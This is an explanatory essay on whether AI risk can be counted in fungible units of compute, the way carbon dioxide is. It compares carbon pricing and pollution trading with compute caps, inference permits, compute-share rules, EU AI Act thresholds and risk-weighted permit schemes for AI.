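# Why AI risk is not interchangeable across models, users and deployments

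## Why a tonne of carbon dioxide can be traded

Rules that limit a harmful activity usually need a unit to count, and climate policy counts tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would count compute, the computation used to train or run a model, and cap it or charge for it much as governments already do with carbon. The analogy depends on the units being fungible, which means that swapping one for another leaves the outcome that matters unchanged. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are very nearly fungible, but AI models may be far from it, since the expected harm from a model seems to depend on who holds it and what they can do with it.

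### One atmosphere

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Overview of Greenhouse Gases*, carbon dioxide and the other main greenhouse gases stay in the air long enough to become well mixed, so the concentration of each is roughly the same all over the world, whatever the source of the emissions. Economists call such a gas a uniformly mixed pollutant. A tonne from a cement works in Poland and a tonne from a ferry in Chile join the same global stock. Some regions warm faster than others, but where the gas was emitted does not affect which regions those are.

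Each tonne also adds about the same amount of warming. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, from the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, describes a near-linear relationship between the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted and the warming it causes. Each 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C. That range is wide, but it applies to every tonne alike, so scientists can be quite unsure how much harm a tonne does and still be confident that any two tonnes do the same harm. A government needs to know the size of the effect to decide how many tonnes to allow, but it only needs to know that the effect is the same for every tonne to let firms trade them.

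Two tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted from different chimneys in the same year do the same harm. A tonne emitted in 2060 might not do the same harm as one emitted today, because the damage from warming may well grow faster than the temperature does.

### A budget, a market and a charge

A carbon budget follows from the near-linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming. The IPCC defines it as the maximum cumulative net emissions of carbon dioxide that would limit warming to a given level with a given probability. Counting from the start of 2020, the panel estimated the budget for 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within the limit, and 300 billion for an 83% chance. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, an annual update from an international research team, puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and projects total emissions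 of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. It does not bind anyone until governments divide it up.

Cap-and-trade is one way of dividing a limit on pollution among polluters. *Apples for Oranges* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2001) sets out the usual steps. Officials choose an acceptable total for a pollutant, issue permits that add up to that total and share them out among the polluters. Each holder may then use a permit or sell it to someone else, who can pollute in the seller's place. In the European Union's scheme, a permit gives its holder the right to emit one tonne, and the European Commission (2016) describes these permits as the scheme's "currency". Between 2013 and 2020, the EU lowered the cap on power stations and other fixed installations by 1.74% a year.

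Trading saves money because some firms can cut emissions for less than others. Suppose one firm can avoid a tonne for 10 euros and another can do it only for 50. At a permit price of 30 euros, the first firm makes an extra cut and sells its spare permit to the second. Each is 20 euros better off, and total emissions are unchanged. DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, says that technical measures to avoid a tonne are worth taking if they cost less than a permit. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, note that every textbook on environmental economics explains that requiring identical cuts from everyone wastes money because costs vary. For the American market in sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, Salzman and Ruhl cite estimates that compliance cost up to 40% less than it would have under conventional rules.

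A government can also tax each tonne of carbon dioxide instead of issuing permits. Firms cut emissions wherever that costs less than paying the tax, so the cheap cuts are made and the expensive ones are not, as with permits. A tax fixes the price of a tonne but not total emissions, the reverse of a cap. It is the simplest example of a per-unit obligation, meaning any duty that grows with the number of units. In AI policy, such an obligation could be a fee per unit of compute or a requirement to spend a fixed share of compute on safety work.

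The World Bank's *Explore Carbon Pricing Worldwide* lists 47 carbon taxes and 40 emissions trading systems in 2026. Together they cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly 21 dollars a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026). Someone who wants to limit AI risk by counting units can therefore cite carbon pricing as a working example, but carbon pricing works under a condition that can be stated simply.

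### The equal-damage condition

Let eᵢ stand for the emissions of source i, and dᵢ for the damage that one unit from that source does. Total damage D is the sum over all sources:

D = d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … + dₙeₙ

Suppose a regulator wants to hold D to some level as cheaply as possible. Cutting one more unit at source i costs cᵢ and prevents dᵢ of damage, so the cost per unit of damage prevented is cᵢ/dᵢ. The cheapest plan makes this ratio the same at every source. If it were lower at one source than at another, the regulator could shift some of the cuts to the cheaper source and prevent the same damage for less.

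A permit market equalises cᵢ instead, because every firm cuts until cutting one more unit would cost as much as a permit, and all firms face the same permit price. This gives the cheapest plan only if every dᵢ is equal. For carbon dioxide the dᵢ are close enough to equal that the market produces the cheapest plan without anyone having to design it.

Suppose the condition fails for two firms, so that a unit of emissions causes damage of 1 if it comes from the first and 3 if it comes from the second. If the first sells a one-unit permit to the second, total emissions stay the same but total damage rises by 2. Both firms have gained while obeying the rules. The extra damage doesn't appear in the scheme's accounts because they record only the emissions, eᵢ.

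The economist Tom Tietenberg holds policy to a stricter standard, full economic efficiency, in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (1995). This standard requires the cost of the last cut in emissions at each source to equal the damage that cut prevents. A single price can achieve this only when a unit of emissions does the same damage whatever its source. Otherwise the right price depends on the source's location, the local weather, the height of the chimney and how sensitive the land downwind is.

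One d per source may not be enough, because a source can affect different places by different amounts. *Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, an article on local air quality, uses a table of values in which dᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit from source i adds to the pollution at place j. A scheme built on such a table would require a firm to hold a separate permit for every place it affects, and Tietenberg points out that the transactions become complicated when there are many places. Simple emission permits avoid this complication by ignoring location, but they can produce hot spots, which are unacceptably high local concentrations that arise when permits cluster in vulnerable areas.

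A simple trading scheme can work even when damage varies by location, and Tietenberg gives three cases in which regulators had good reasons to ignore location. When the United States phased lead out of petrol, pipelines blended fuel from different refineries, which averaged out the differences that trading introduced. In the sulphur programme, modelling beforehand indicated that free trading would put the cuts in the same areas that a more elaborate system would have targeted. In Santiago, Chile, the required cuts in airborne particles were so deep that any distortion from trading seemed small by comparison. Schlenker makes a similar point about the sulphur markets in *Comment*, a response to a chapter on carbon pricing, arguing that pricing pollution can greatly improve efficiency even when it accounts imperfectly for geography. Anyone arguing against treating units as interchangeable therefore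 has to show that the differences between them are large and that nothing in the system cancels them out.

### Space, type and time

Salzman and Ruhl sort the ways in which units can differ under three headings.

Location is the most familiar reason that two units may not be interchangeable. American developers who drain a wetland can compensate by paying to restore one elsewhere, with the trade usually measured in acres. The lost acre may have filtered water and held back floods for a large town, while the restored acre does the same for hardly anyone. The same problem arises with air pollution. In the best-known case, a Los Angeles scheme let oil refineries keep polluting if they scrapped enough old cars.

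Pollutants in the same category can differ in kind. Volatile organic compounds, a group of vapours that help to form smog, include more than 600 substances. Some react much more readily than others, and a few, such as benzene, are serious carcinogens. Trading schemes have still treated a ton of one as equal to a ton of any other.

Time matters even when the substance and the place stay the same. Because smog needs both nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, extra vapour adds to ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, on days when nitrogen oxides are abundant but not when they are scarce. Replacing what was lost can also take time. If a developer destroys a mature forested wetland and plants seedlings somewhere else, the acres balance at once, but the new habitat takes years to match the old one.

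Environmental law relies almost entirely on proxies, as Salzman and Ruhl observe. People care about dead lakes and damaged lungs, but the law counts tons of sulphur because inspectors can measure them at the chimney. For carbon, the ideal unit would be the cost to society of each emission, which nobody can calculate with any certainty. Schemes that cover several greenhouse gases instead use global warming potential, which the EPA defines as the energy that one ton of a gas will absorb over a set period, typically 100 years, relative to one ton of carbon dioxide. This allows methane and carbon dioxide to be counted in the same unit, but Salzman and Ruhl complain that it also hides how much less certain governments are about methane emissions than about some of the other gases. Using a proxy is therefore not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the proxy stops tracking the harm, because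 trades are based on the proxy.

### Three designs for a unit

Salzman and Ruhl use "currency" to mean a unit of account, the quantity counted under a rule. They describe three ways to design one.

A simple unit counts one obvious thing, such as acres or tons, and leaves out everything else. Even so, everyone involved understands what is being traded, outsiders can follow the deal, and schemes of this kind do work. Regulators often make up for what the unit leaves out by restricting who may trade, and where and when. Salzman and Ruhl find that cruder units regularly come with tighter restrictions.

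A comprehensive unit includes the features that a simple unit leaves out. The paper gives the example of a trade in marbles, some of which are radioactive. Counting the marbles by number and colour would miss what matters most, so the unit should also measure radioactivity. For wetlands, the unit might combine acreage with the capacity to filter water and hold floods, and with the number of people nearby who benefit. The drawback is the cost of measuring every feature for every trade, which can rise until the parties stop trading. In wetland markets, the paper reports, simple units have tended to replace complex ones.

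A universal unit converts every harm into money or risk, such as deaths per 100,000 people. In principle, this would let regulators compare any harm with any other, but trading schemes have seldom used it. Some losses, such as the loss of a habitat, have little to do with human health and are hard to express as a risk. The calculations can take months, which is too slow for a working market. An honest risk assessment also produces a range, while a permit has to be for a definite amount. This last problem looks the hardest to solve, because a better method may narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure.

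### From tonnes to models

Salzman and Ruhl wrote about wetlands and air pollution, but their headings apply to AI with little adjustment. Expected harm takes the place of damage. It is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. The unit is a quantity of compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Then dᵢ is the expected harm per unit of compute for a particular model in a particular situation.

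AI risk would differ in type because the same amount of training can produce different skills, and because models can have different safeguards, the measures that limit what a model will do and for whom. The equivalent of a difference in space is a difference in who holds the model, such as a hospital or a criminal gang, and in where it is used, such as a chat window or the controls of a power grid. Time matters because the world's defences and the rival models on offer both change. How a developer releases the model affects all three. The developer can keep it in-house, offer it as a service, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then download and run. This choice affects who holds the model and which safeguards stay in place.

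The same designs can be applied to AI. The simple unit would be an amount of compute, accepting that compute measures risk imperfectly. Weighting that compute by risk, so that a more dangerous model uses up more permits, moves towards a comprehensive unit. Capping estimated risk itself would require a universal unit, with the difficulties that Salzman and Ruhl found in that design. A fourth option is to abandon a common unit and attach duties directly to firms, users and uses.

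Which of these is sensible depends on the factual claim that the expected harm from an AI model varies so much with the model, its holder, its safeguards, its setting, its release form and the date that equal amounts of compute do not represent equal amounts of risk. This claim could be wrong if the variation is modest, if compute tracks harm closely enough for a crude count to work, or if AI has some equivalent of the petrol pipelines, a process that blends the differences away before they matter.

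## The case for counting compute and accepting a crude unit

Many people who want to regulate AI by counting compute accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. They argue that a regulator can measure compute and an outsider can check the measurement, neither of which is possible for risk itself. Salzman and Ruhl reported that wetland markets tended to settle on simple units for much the same reason.

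### What an inspector can measure

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of an AI model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. An inspector can count the chips and look up how fast they run. Only one firm can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. In contrast, anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost. This difference matters for any permit scheme, because a permit is worth paying for only if people cannot carry out the permitted activity without one.

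Compute is also simple to calculate. A single Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 such chips about a year. Because runs of this size are expensive, developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or its training data.

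Heim and Koessler add that the count is hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a threshold that high does not affect universities and small firms.

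*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also makes a political argument. It points out that a limit on compute would apply to every leading firm equally. A government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked. A firm might still bribe an official to overlook forbidden work, but someone could find the violation in the records. Bias would be much harder to prove if the rule depended on an assessor's opinion of how dangerous a firm was.

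This seems right up to a point. Equal rules can have very unequal effects. A requirement to use most of one's compute to serve customers would be a light burden for a firm with hundreds of millions of users and a heavy one for a laboratory with hardly any, and the officials who set the percentage will know which firms it would burden most. But they would at least have to set one percentage for everybody, in public.

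### A ceiling on single models

The bluntest way to regulate AI by compute is to ban models above a set limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty, written with Akash Wasil, that sets two thresholds. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, including military ones. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. States would declare their large concentrations of chips, accept inspections and prepare to stop any training run that crossed the upper threshold.

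The draft calls both lines imperfect proxies. It provides for a conference at least once a year to revise the ban, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute as algorithms improve. *Taking control* (2023) described a route to a treaty in which the United States and Britain would cap compute at home, and the first country to adopt the whole regime would then draft the treaty. It argued that governments could monitor a cap because few data centres were powerful enough for advanced AI.

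A carbon market caps total emissions, whereas the treaty caps the size of each model and not the world's total compute, so a hundred firms could each train a model just below the line. There are no permits to trade, so the treaty does not need two models of the same size to be equally dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions that a training threshold does need: advanced models must still require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that can be trained below the line must remain non-dangerous.

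The 2023 figures are now out of date. Training runs for the best models are approaching 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the level of the proposed ban, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). Adopting the old number today would mean withdrawing models already in wide use. The idea is still discussed, though, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the draft alongside newer treaty proposals.

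### Permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi propose the closest thing to a carbon market. Their scheme covers only inference, the computation a trained model performs to answer a user. They think a cap on all AI development would harm research, and they note that inference earns most of the revenue and produces a disproportionate share of the emissions. They estimate that OpenAI, at 2.5 billion prompts a day, performs around 10²⁷ operations a year on inference alone, using about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitting about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. They aim to make AI more efficient, reduce its energy use and help academics and small companies compete.

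Each year a public body would give every large company i a number of free allowances, Aᵢ:

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the company's output, measured by the number of operations it has been running. B is a benchmark for the energy that an operation ought to take. (The paper expresses this in watts per FLOP, although an amount of energy would normally be in joules.) Cᵢ is an adjustment that is normally 1. The public body can raise it for a company that uses clean power, or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels or has broken the rules. If the company actually uses Eᵢ of energy per operation, its allowances let it run

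Fᵢ = Aᵢ / Eᵢ = Oᵢ × Cᵢ × (B / Eᵢ)

operations. Take a company with Cᵢ equal to 1 that has been running 100 units of computation and needs 20% less energy per operation than the benchmark. It may run 125 units, or it can stay at 100 and sell a fifth of its allowances. A company that needs 25% more energy than the benchmark may run only 80 units, and has to buy allowances or become more efficient if it wants to carry on as before. Companies can also save unused allowances for later years.

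This "cap-and-trade" formula bases each company's allocation on its own output, whereas an ordinary cap fixes the total first. The total therefore grows with the industry unless officials tighten B faster than output rises. As written, the scheme encourages companies to use less energy per operation but does not firmly limit overall energy use.

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would run fewer operations. They suppose that a company chooses its number of operations, x, to make −x⁻ᵏ − ax as large as possible. The first term stands for performance, which improves with more computation but by less each time, and a is the cost of running one operation. The best choice is

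x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If the right to run an operation has a market price b, then every operation the company runs uses up a right that it could have sold. The cost per operation becomes a + b, and the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1, for instance, a price of three times the running cost would halve the number of operations. The free allocation Fᵢ does not appear in this result because it affects only whether the company buys or sells. A plain charge of b per operation would produce the same reduction. The proof therefore shows that companies compute less when computing costs more. It assumes a price and does not derive the one the market would set.

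The scheme's units come fairly close to meeting the equal-damage condition for energy and emissions. A kilowatt-hour from a given grid causes the same emissions whether the model spent it on a recipe or on a plan for a cyberattack. Grids differ, but the adjustment Cᵢ can partly allow for that. The units are nearly worthless as a measure of misuse risk, because a recipe and an attack plan of equal length would use the same number of allowances. Greater efficiency might even make misuse worse, because a company that halves its energy per operation can answer twice as many requests of both kinds. Bornstein and Bedi do not present the scheme as a defence against misuse, but they hope it will make AI safer indirectly by stopping a handful of companies from controlling the most advanced systems.

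### Fixed shares of a firm's compute

The AI Futures Project instead aims to slow the growth of capabilities, to allow more time to deal with the risk of humans permanently losing control. It was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. One of the project's main options would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a temporary pause.

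Companies would look for ways around both rules. A company could have an outside partner use its models to produce training data, count that as customer use, then take the data back. The proposal would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on what their customers do. A regulator would also struggle to enforce the safety share by separating safety research from capabilities research, because most research improves both. Auditors would instead check that the company had published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it to 25% once the arrangements seem to work.

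These would be large changes. Media reports used in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than serving customers or final training runs. A 70% minimum for customers would have required most of that year's compute to go to serving them instead.

A minimum share can work with a cruder unit than a market can, because no company hands its compute over to another. But it limits the proportion of compute a company may spend on capabilities, not the amount. A company that doubles its data centres also doubles the compute it may spend on capabilities, and 5% of the largest company's chips could be more than everything a small laboratory owns. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant share would cause most of its delay while models were still fairly weak,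 though the group would rather have the delay later, and that it would give a company no credit for choosing a safer but more expensive design. The group would ideally cap each company's estimated risk, but it thinks governments could get compute rules working sooner.

### The lines already in law

Existing laws use compute for a more modest purpose: to decide which models and developers officials should look at. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two thresholds under the European Union's AI Act. Above 10²³ operations, the Commission will generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report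 serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The presumption can be wrong in both directions, and the Act allows for that. A provider may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026.

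A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that firms that do not know the original figure, as many will not, should use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. A firm that exceeds the threshold has provider duties only for its modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the test does not apply to the original provider, whose further training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

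Very few modifications will use a third of the original model's training compute. Heim and Koessler say that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the main training run. Yet Sastry and colleagues warn that changes made after training can make a model less safe even when they use little compute. Compute seems to be the wrong thing to count in the rule for modifiers, because removing a model's safeguards may take hardly any.

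In the United States, a 2023 federal order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it. California's SB 53 uses the same figure and has been in force since January 2026, though its heaviest duties apply only to firms with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's Act, the revoked federal order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

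### How loosely compute tracks capability

Even defenders of compute thresholds call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain with three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, though the risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself. Each link is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates. If, for illustration, every link had a correlation of 0.8 and each stage depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

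*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a well-known counterexample. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects. These models also do better when they spend longer on a question, so part of their ability comes from computation that a training threshold does not count.

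GPT-5 raised a similar problem in 2025. It probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that the earlier trend would have called for about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text before developers refine it in post-training. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, until new methods made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

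Epoch describes the tenfold figure as rough, and it expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. With the same methods, more compute still tends to produce a better model, but a change of methods can put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a slower form of this effect, in which better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

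It is also unclear what the count should include. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A law that counted all compute might therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one that counted only the final run.

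Ball and Ramakrishnan list further disputes. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it is not obvious which model's total should include that compute. Training runs fail and restart from a saved point, and it is unclear whether the lost work should count. A future model might keep learning after its release, which would make training hard to separate from use. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because everything after it added so little compute. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of the total and was growing. A regulator can settle each of these points by rule, but the rules may differ from one state to the next, and developers will have a reason to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

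### Triggers and tradable units

Heim and Koessler answer much of this by proposing that compute serve only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, with the developer's obligations based on tests of the model itself. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final requirements. The EU does something similar with online platforms. A service must assess the risks it creates once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the Union, though nobody supposes that all platforms above that number are equally harmful.

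A compute filter needs only a rough correlation with risk. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests and can then ask for an exemption, as in the EU. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the model may go unexamined, and o1-mini shows that a small model can be unexpectedly capable. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps only if someone notices them. These are good reasons to add other triggers, but they do not make the filter useless.

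Miotti's treaty fits this reasoning less well because it uses the same crude measure to impose a ban, which is about the most burdensome requirement possible. A supporter could answer that wrongly permitting a dangerous model might do far more harm than wrongly banning some useful ones. The draft also allows an international agency to lift the ban if it finds compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI safely.

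Compute must track harm much more closely for a tradable permit than for a filter, and even a perfect ranking of models by danger would not be enough for a permit. Suppose that expected harm rises with the square of training compute, so a model trained with one unit has a harm of 1 and one trained with ten units has a harm of 100. A threshold at five units would separate the two without error. But suppose ten firms each hold a permit for one unit, and nine of them sell to the tenth. Before the sales, there are ten small models with a combined harm of 10. Afterwards, there is one large model with a harm of 100, although total compute has not changed. If harm rose more slowly than compute, the same sales would reduce the combined harm.

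Compute would meet the equal-damage condition only if harm were proportional to it, at the same rate for every developer and model. If firms could save permits, the rate would also have to stay constant over time, because a permit saved for three years would allow a more capable model than it would have when new. A regulator could try to restore equality by giving each unit a risk weight, but that would require estimating the risks, which counting compute was meant to avoid.

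## The case for weighting each unit by its risk

Supporters of risk-weighted compute think the benefits would justify the work of estimating each model's risk. Careful developers would need fewer permits and so would save money. Regulators of air and water pollution have faced the same choice between plain and weighted units for decades, and economists have measured some of the consequences.

### Permits that cost more for riskier models

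In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a weighted permit scheme for training AI models. His research covers the economics of AI governance, including tradable compute permits, according to the World Economic Forum.

His scheme would apply only to high-stakes training runs, which a regulator would identify from compute thresholds and related signs of capability. The regulator would cap the compute available for those runs over a set period, and developers would need permits for them, counted in units of compute. Independent evaluations would inform a risk weight, which would multiply the number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute. Developers that demonstrated stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits, and the others would need more. Developers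 could trade permits, which Christoph expects to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses.

Inspectors would audit developers at random rather than watch every run, and would impose escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. The regulator would auction permits and could use the revenue to fund auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that carbon markets took years to calibrate. He wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. A regulator would struggle to define a high-stakes run, and developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold. Governments could also use the monitoring to surveil private research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for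 updating it, and Christoph's regulator would also need a mechanism for updating the weights.

### The arithmetic for one firm

Christoph does not give a formula, but the obligation he describes amounts to

P = w × C

where C is the compute used in a run, w is the risk weight and P is the number of permits the developer must give up.

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations at a weight of 1, and a firm plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 units. If evaluators find its safeguards weak and the regulator sets a weight of 1.5, the firm needs 750 permits. If the firm then tightens its security, improves the filters that block dangerous requests and checks its customers more carefully, its weight might fall to 0.9, and the same run would need only 450 permits. At a hypothetical price of $200,000 per permit, the improvements save $60 million, so they are worth making if they cost less than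 that. A plain count would require 500 permits in both cases, so the firm would save nothing on permits by improving.

On the same figures, if a firm could save $60 million by cheating and auditors checked one run in ten, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

A firm that already holds 750 permits might prefer to keep them all and train a bigger model. At a weight of 0.9, they cover about 833 units of compute, two-thirds more than before. The scheme therefore caps the industry's risk-weighted compute, although Christoph describes it as a cap on compute itself. If the average weight fell to 0.8, developers could use 25% more compute than at a weight of 1.

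The scheme should work this way if the weights are right. But if the firm's true weight has fallen only to 1.2, its larger run carries a risk of 833 × 1.2, or about 1,000, compared with 750 before the improvements. Overrating a safeguard can therefore leave the public worse off than if the firm had not adopted it. If risk rises faster than compute, the weight also has to increase with the size of the run.

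### Weights for nitrogen and sulphur

A proposal for Long Island Sound, an arm of the Atlantic beside New York, is a simple example of weighting. Nitrogen from water treatment plants was depleting the water's oxygen. Salzman and Ruhl explain that currents made the shortage worst at the western end, and that a pound of nitrogen contributed more or less to it depending on where a plant released it. The people studying a trading programme proposed dividing the Sound into zones. The zone with the greatest effect on the western end would have a value of 1.0, and the others would have proportionally lower values.

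These values give a trading ratio for any pair of zones. If a zone had a value of 0.25, a plant there would have to cut four pounds to offset one extra pound in the zone valued at 1.0. Risk weights for AI would work the same way. If a developer with a weight of 0.9 gave up five units of compute, a developer with a weight of 1.5 could use only three more.

Zones are a fairly crude form of weighting, since every plant in a zone has the same value. The designers also based the weights only on the harm that mattered most to them, the effect on the western end, although nitrogen used up oxygen close to each plant too.

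In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) went much further and estimated the damage done by each source of American air pollution. They describe the method in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank. Their computer model covered about 10,000 sources and six pollutants. It first calculated the total damage from a year's emissions, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and calculated the total again. The difference was the damage done by that ton. Repeating this for every source and pollutant took about 60,000 runs.

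Most of the damage came from early deaths, so the results depended heavily on how many people lived downwind. A ton of sulphur dioxide from Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, did about 50 times as much damage as a ton from rural Klamath County, Oregon. A ton of fine particles from the largest cities did about 170 times as much damage as a ton from the cleanest rural locations. Muller and Mendelsohn proposed using these figures as trading ratios, so a source in Hudson County would need 50 tons from Klamath County to cover one ton of its own.

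They estimated that damage-based ratios would have improved the existing sulphur dioxide market for power plants by $310 million to $940 million a year. They also estimated that setting the right cap and covering more sources could save many times that amount. A government designing a permit scheme for AI might likewise gain more from choosing a good cap and covering the right developers than from refining the weights.

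Fraas and Lutter (2012) soon disputed the estimates in a comment on *Efficient Pollution Regulation*. They pointed out that the estimated damage from nitrogen oxides was negative in many urban counties, because in some city air an extra ton can reduce ozone. A trading ratio cannot easily handle a source whose pollution appears to be beneficial. Fraas and Lutter also rejected the claim that damage estimates for individual sources were ready for use in regulation. Muller and Mendelsohn (2012) replied on how to treat negative damages and how statistical uncertainty affects the ratios. They also published a correction that updated the mortality rates in the 2009 paper. If regulators had already adopted the ratios, that correction could have changed the value of every permit.

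### When costs turn out higher than expected

Weighting by damage is bound to help if the regulator knows both the damage and the cost of reducing emissions. Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, asked whether it still helps when the regulator is unsure about both. They studied the NOx Budget Program, an American market that let power plants trade nitrogen oxide permits ton for ton, regardless of location. Using data from the programme, they compared the actual market with a hypothetical one in which a permit's value depended on damage, counting both the harm avoided and the cost of avoiding it.

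The simple market performed better. Fowlie and Muller call this surprising in their 2013 working paper and explain that cutting emissions appears to have cost more than expected. They also considered a tax on each ton that varied with the damage, and it remained the best policy even when costs differed from expectations.

For example, a ton of pollution might do $10 of damage if it comes from a rural plant and $20 if it comes from an urban one. At either plant, the first ton costs almost nothing to cut, and each further ton costs $1 more than the one before. The best plan is then to cut 10 tons at the rural plant and 20 at the urban one, which prevents $500 of damage. A regulator could require a total cut of 30 tons, require firms to prevent $500 of damage, or charge each plant for the damage it does. The table gives the damage prevented minus the cost of the cuts under each policy, first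 with costs as expected and then with the urban plant's costs doubled.

| Rule | Costs as expected | Urban plant's costs double |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cap on tons | $225 | $100 |
| Cap weighted by damage | $250 | $83 |
| Charge based on damage | $250 | $150 |

The weighted cap works well when costs are as expected. When costs rise, firms still have to prevent $500 of damage, although much of it is no longer worth preventing. Under the plain cap, firms can shift cuts to the rural plant, where they do less good but cost much less. Under the charge, firms can stop once cutting another ton would cost more than the damage that ton does.

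Christoph's scheme resembles the weighted cap, the kind of rule that did worse in Fowlie and Muller's comparison. A regulator worried about this could charge for risk-weighted compute instead of capping it, or sell extra permits if the price rose too high. But the charge does better in the example partly because each additional ton does the same damage. If harm from AI rises sharply beyond some level, a firm limit might be worth the extra cost, and people who fear a catastrophe will probably prefer one.

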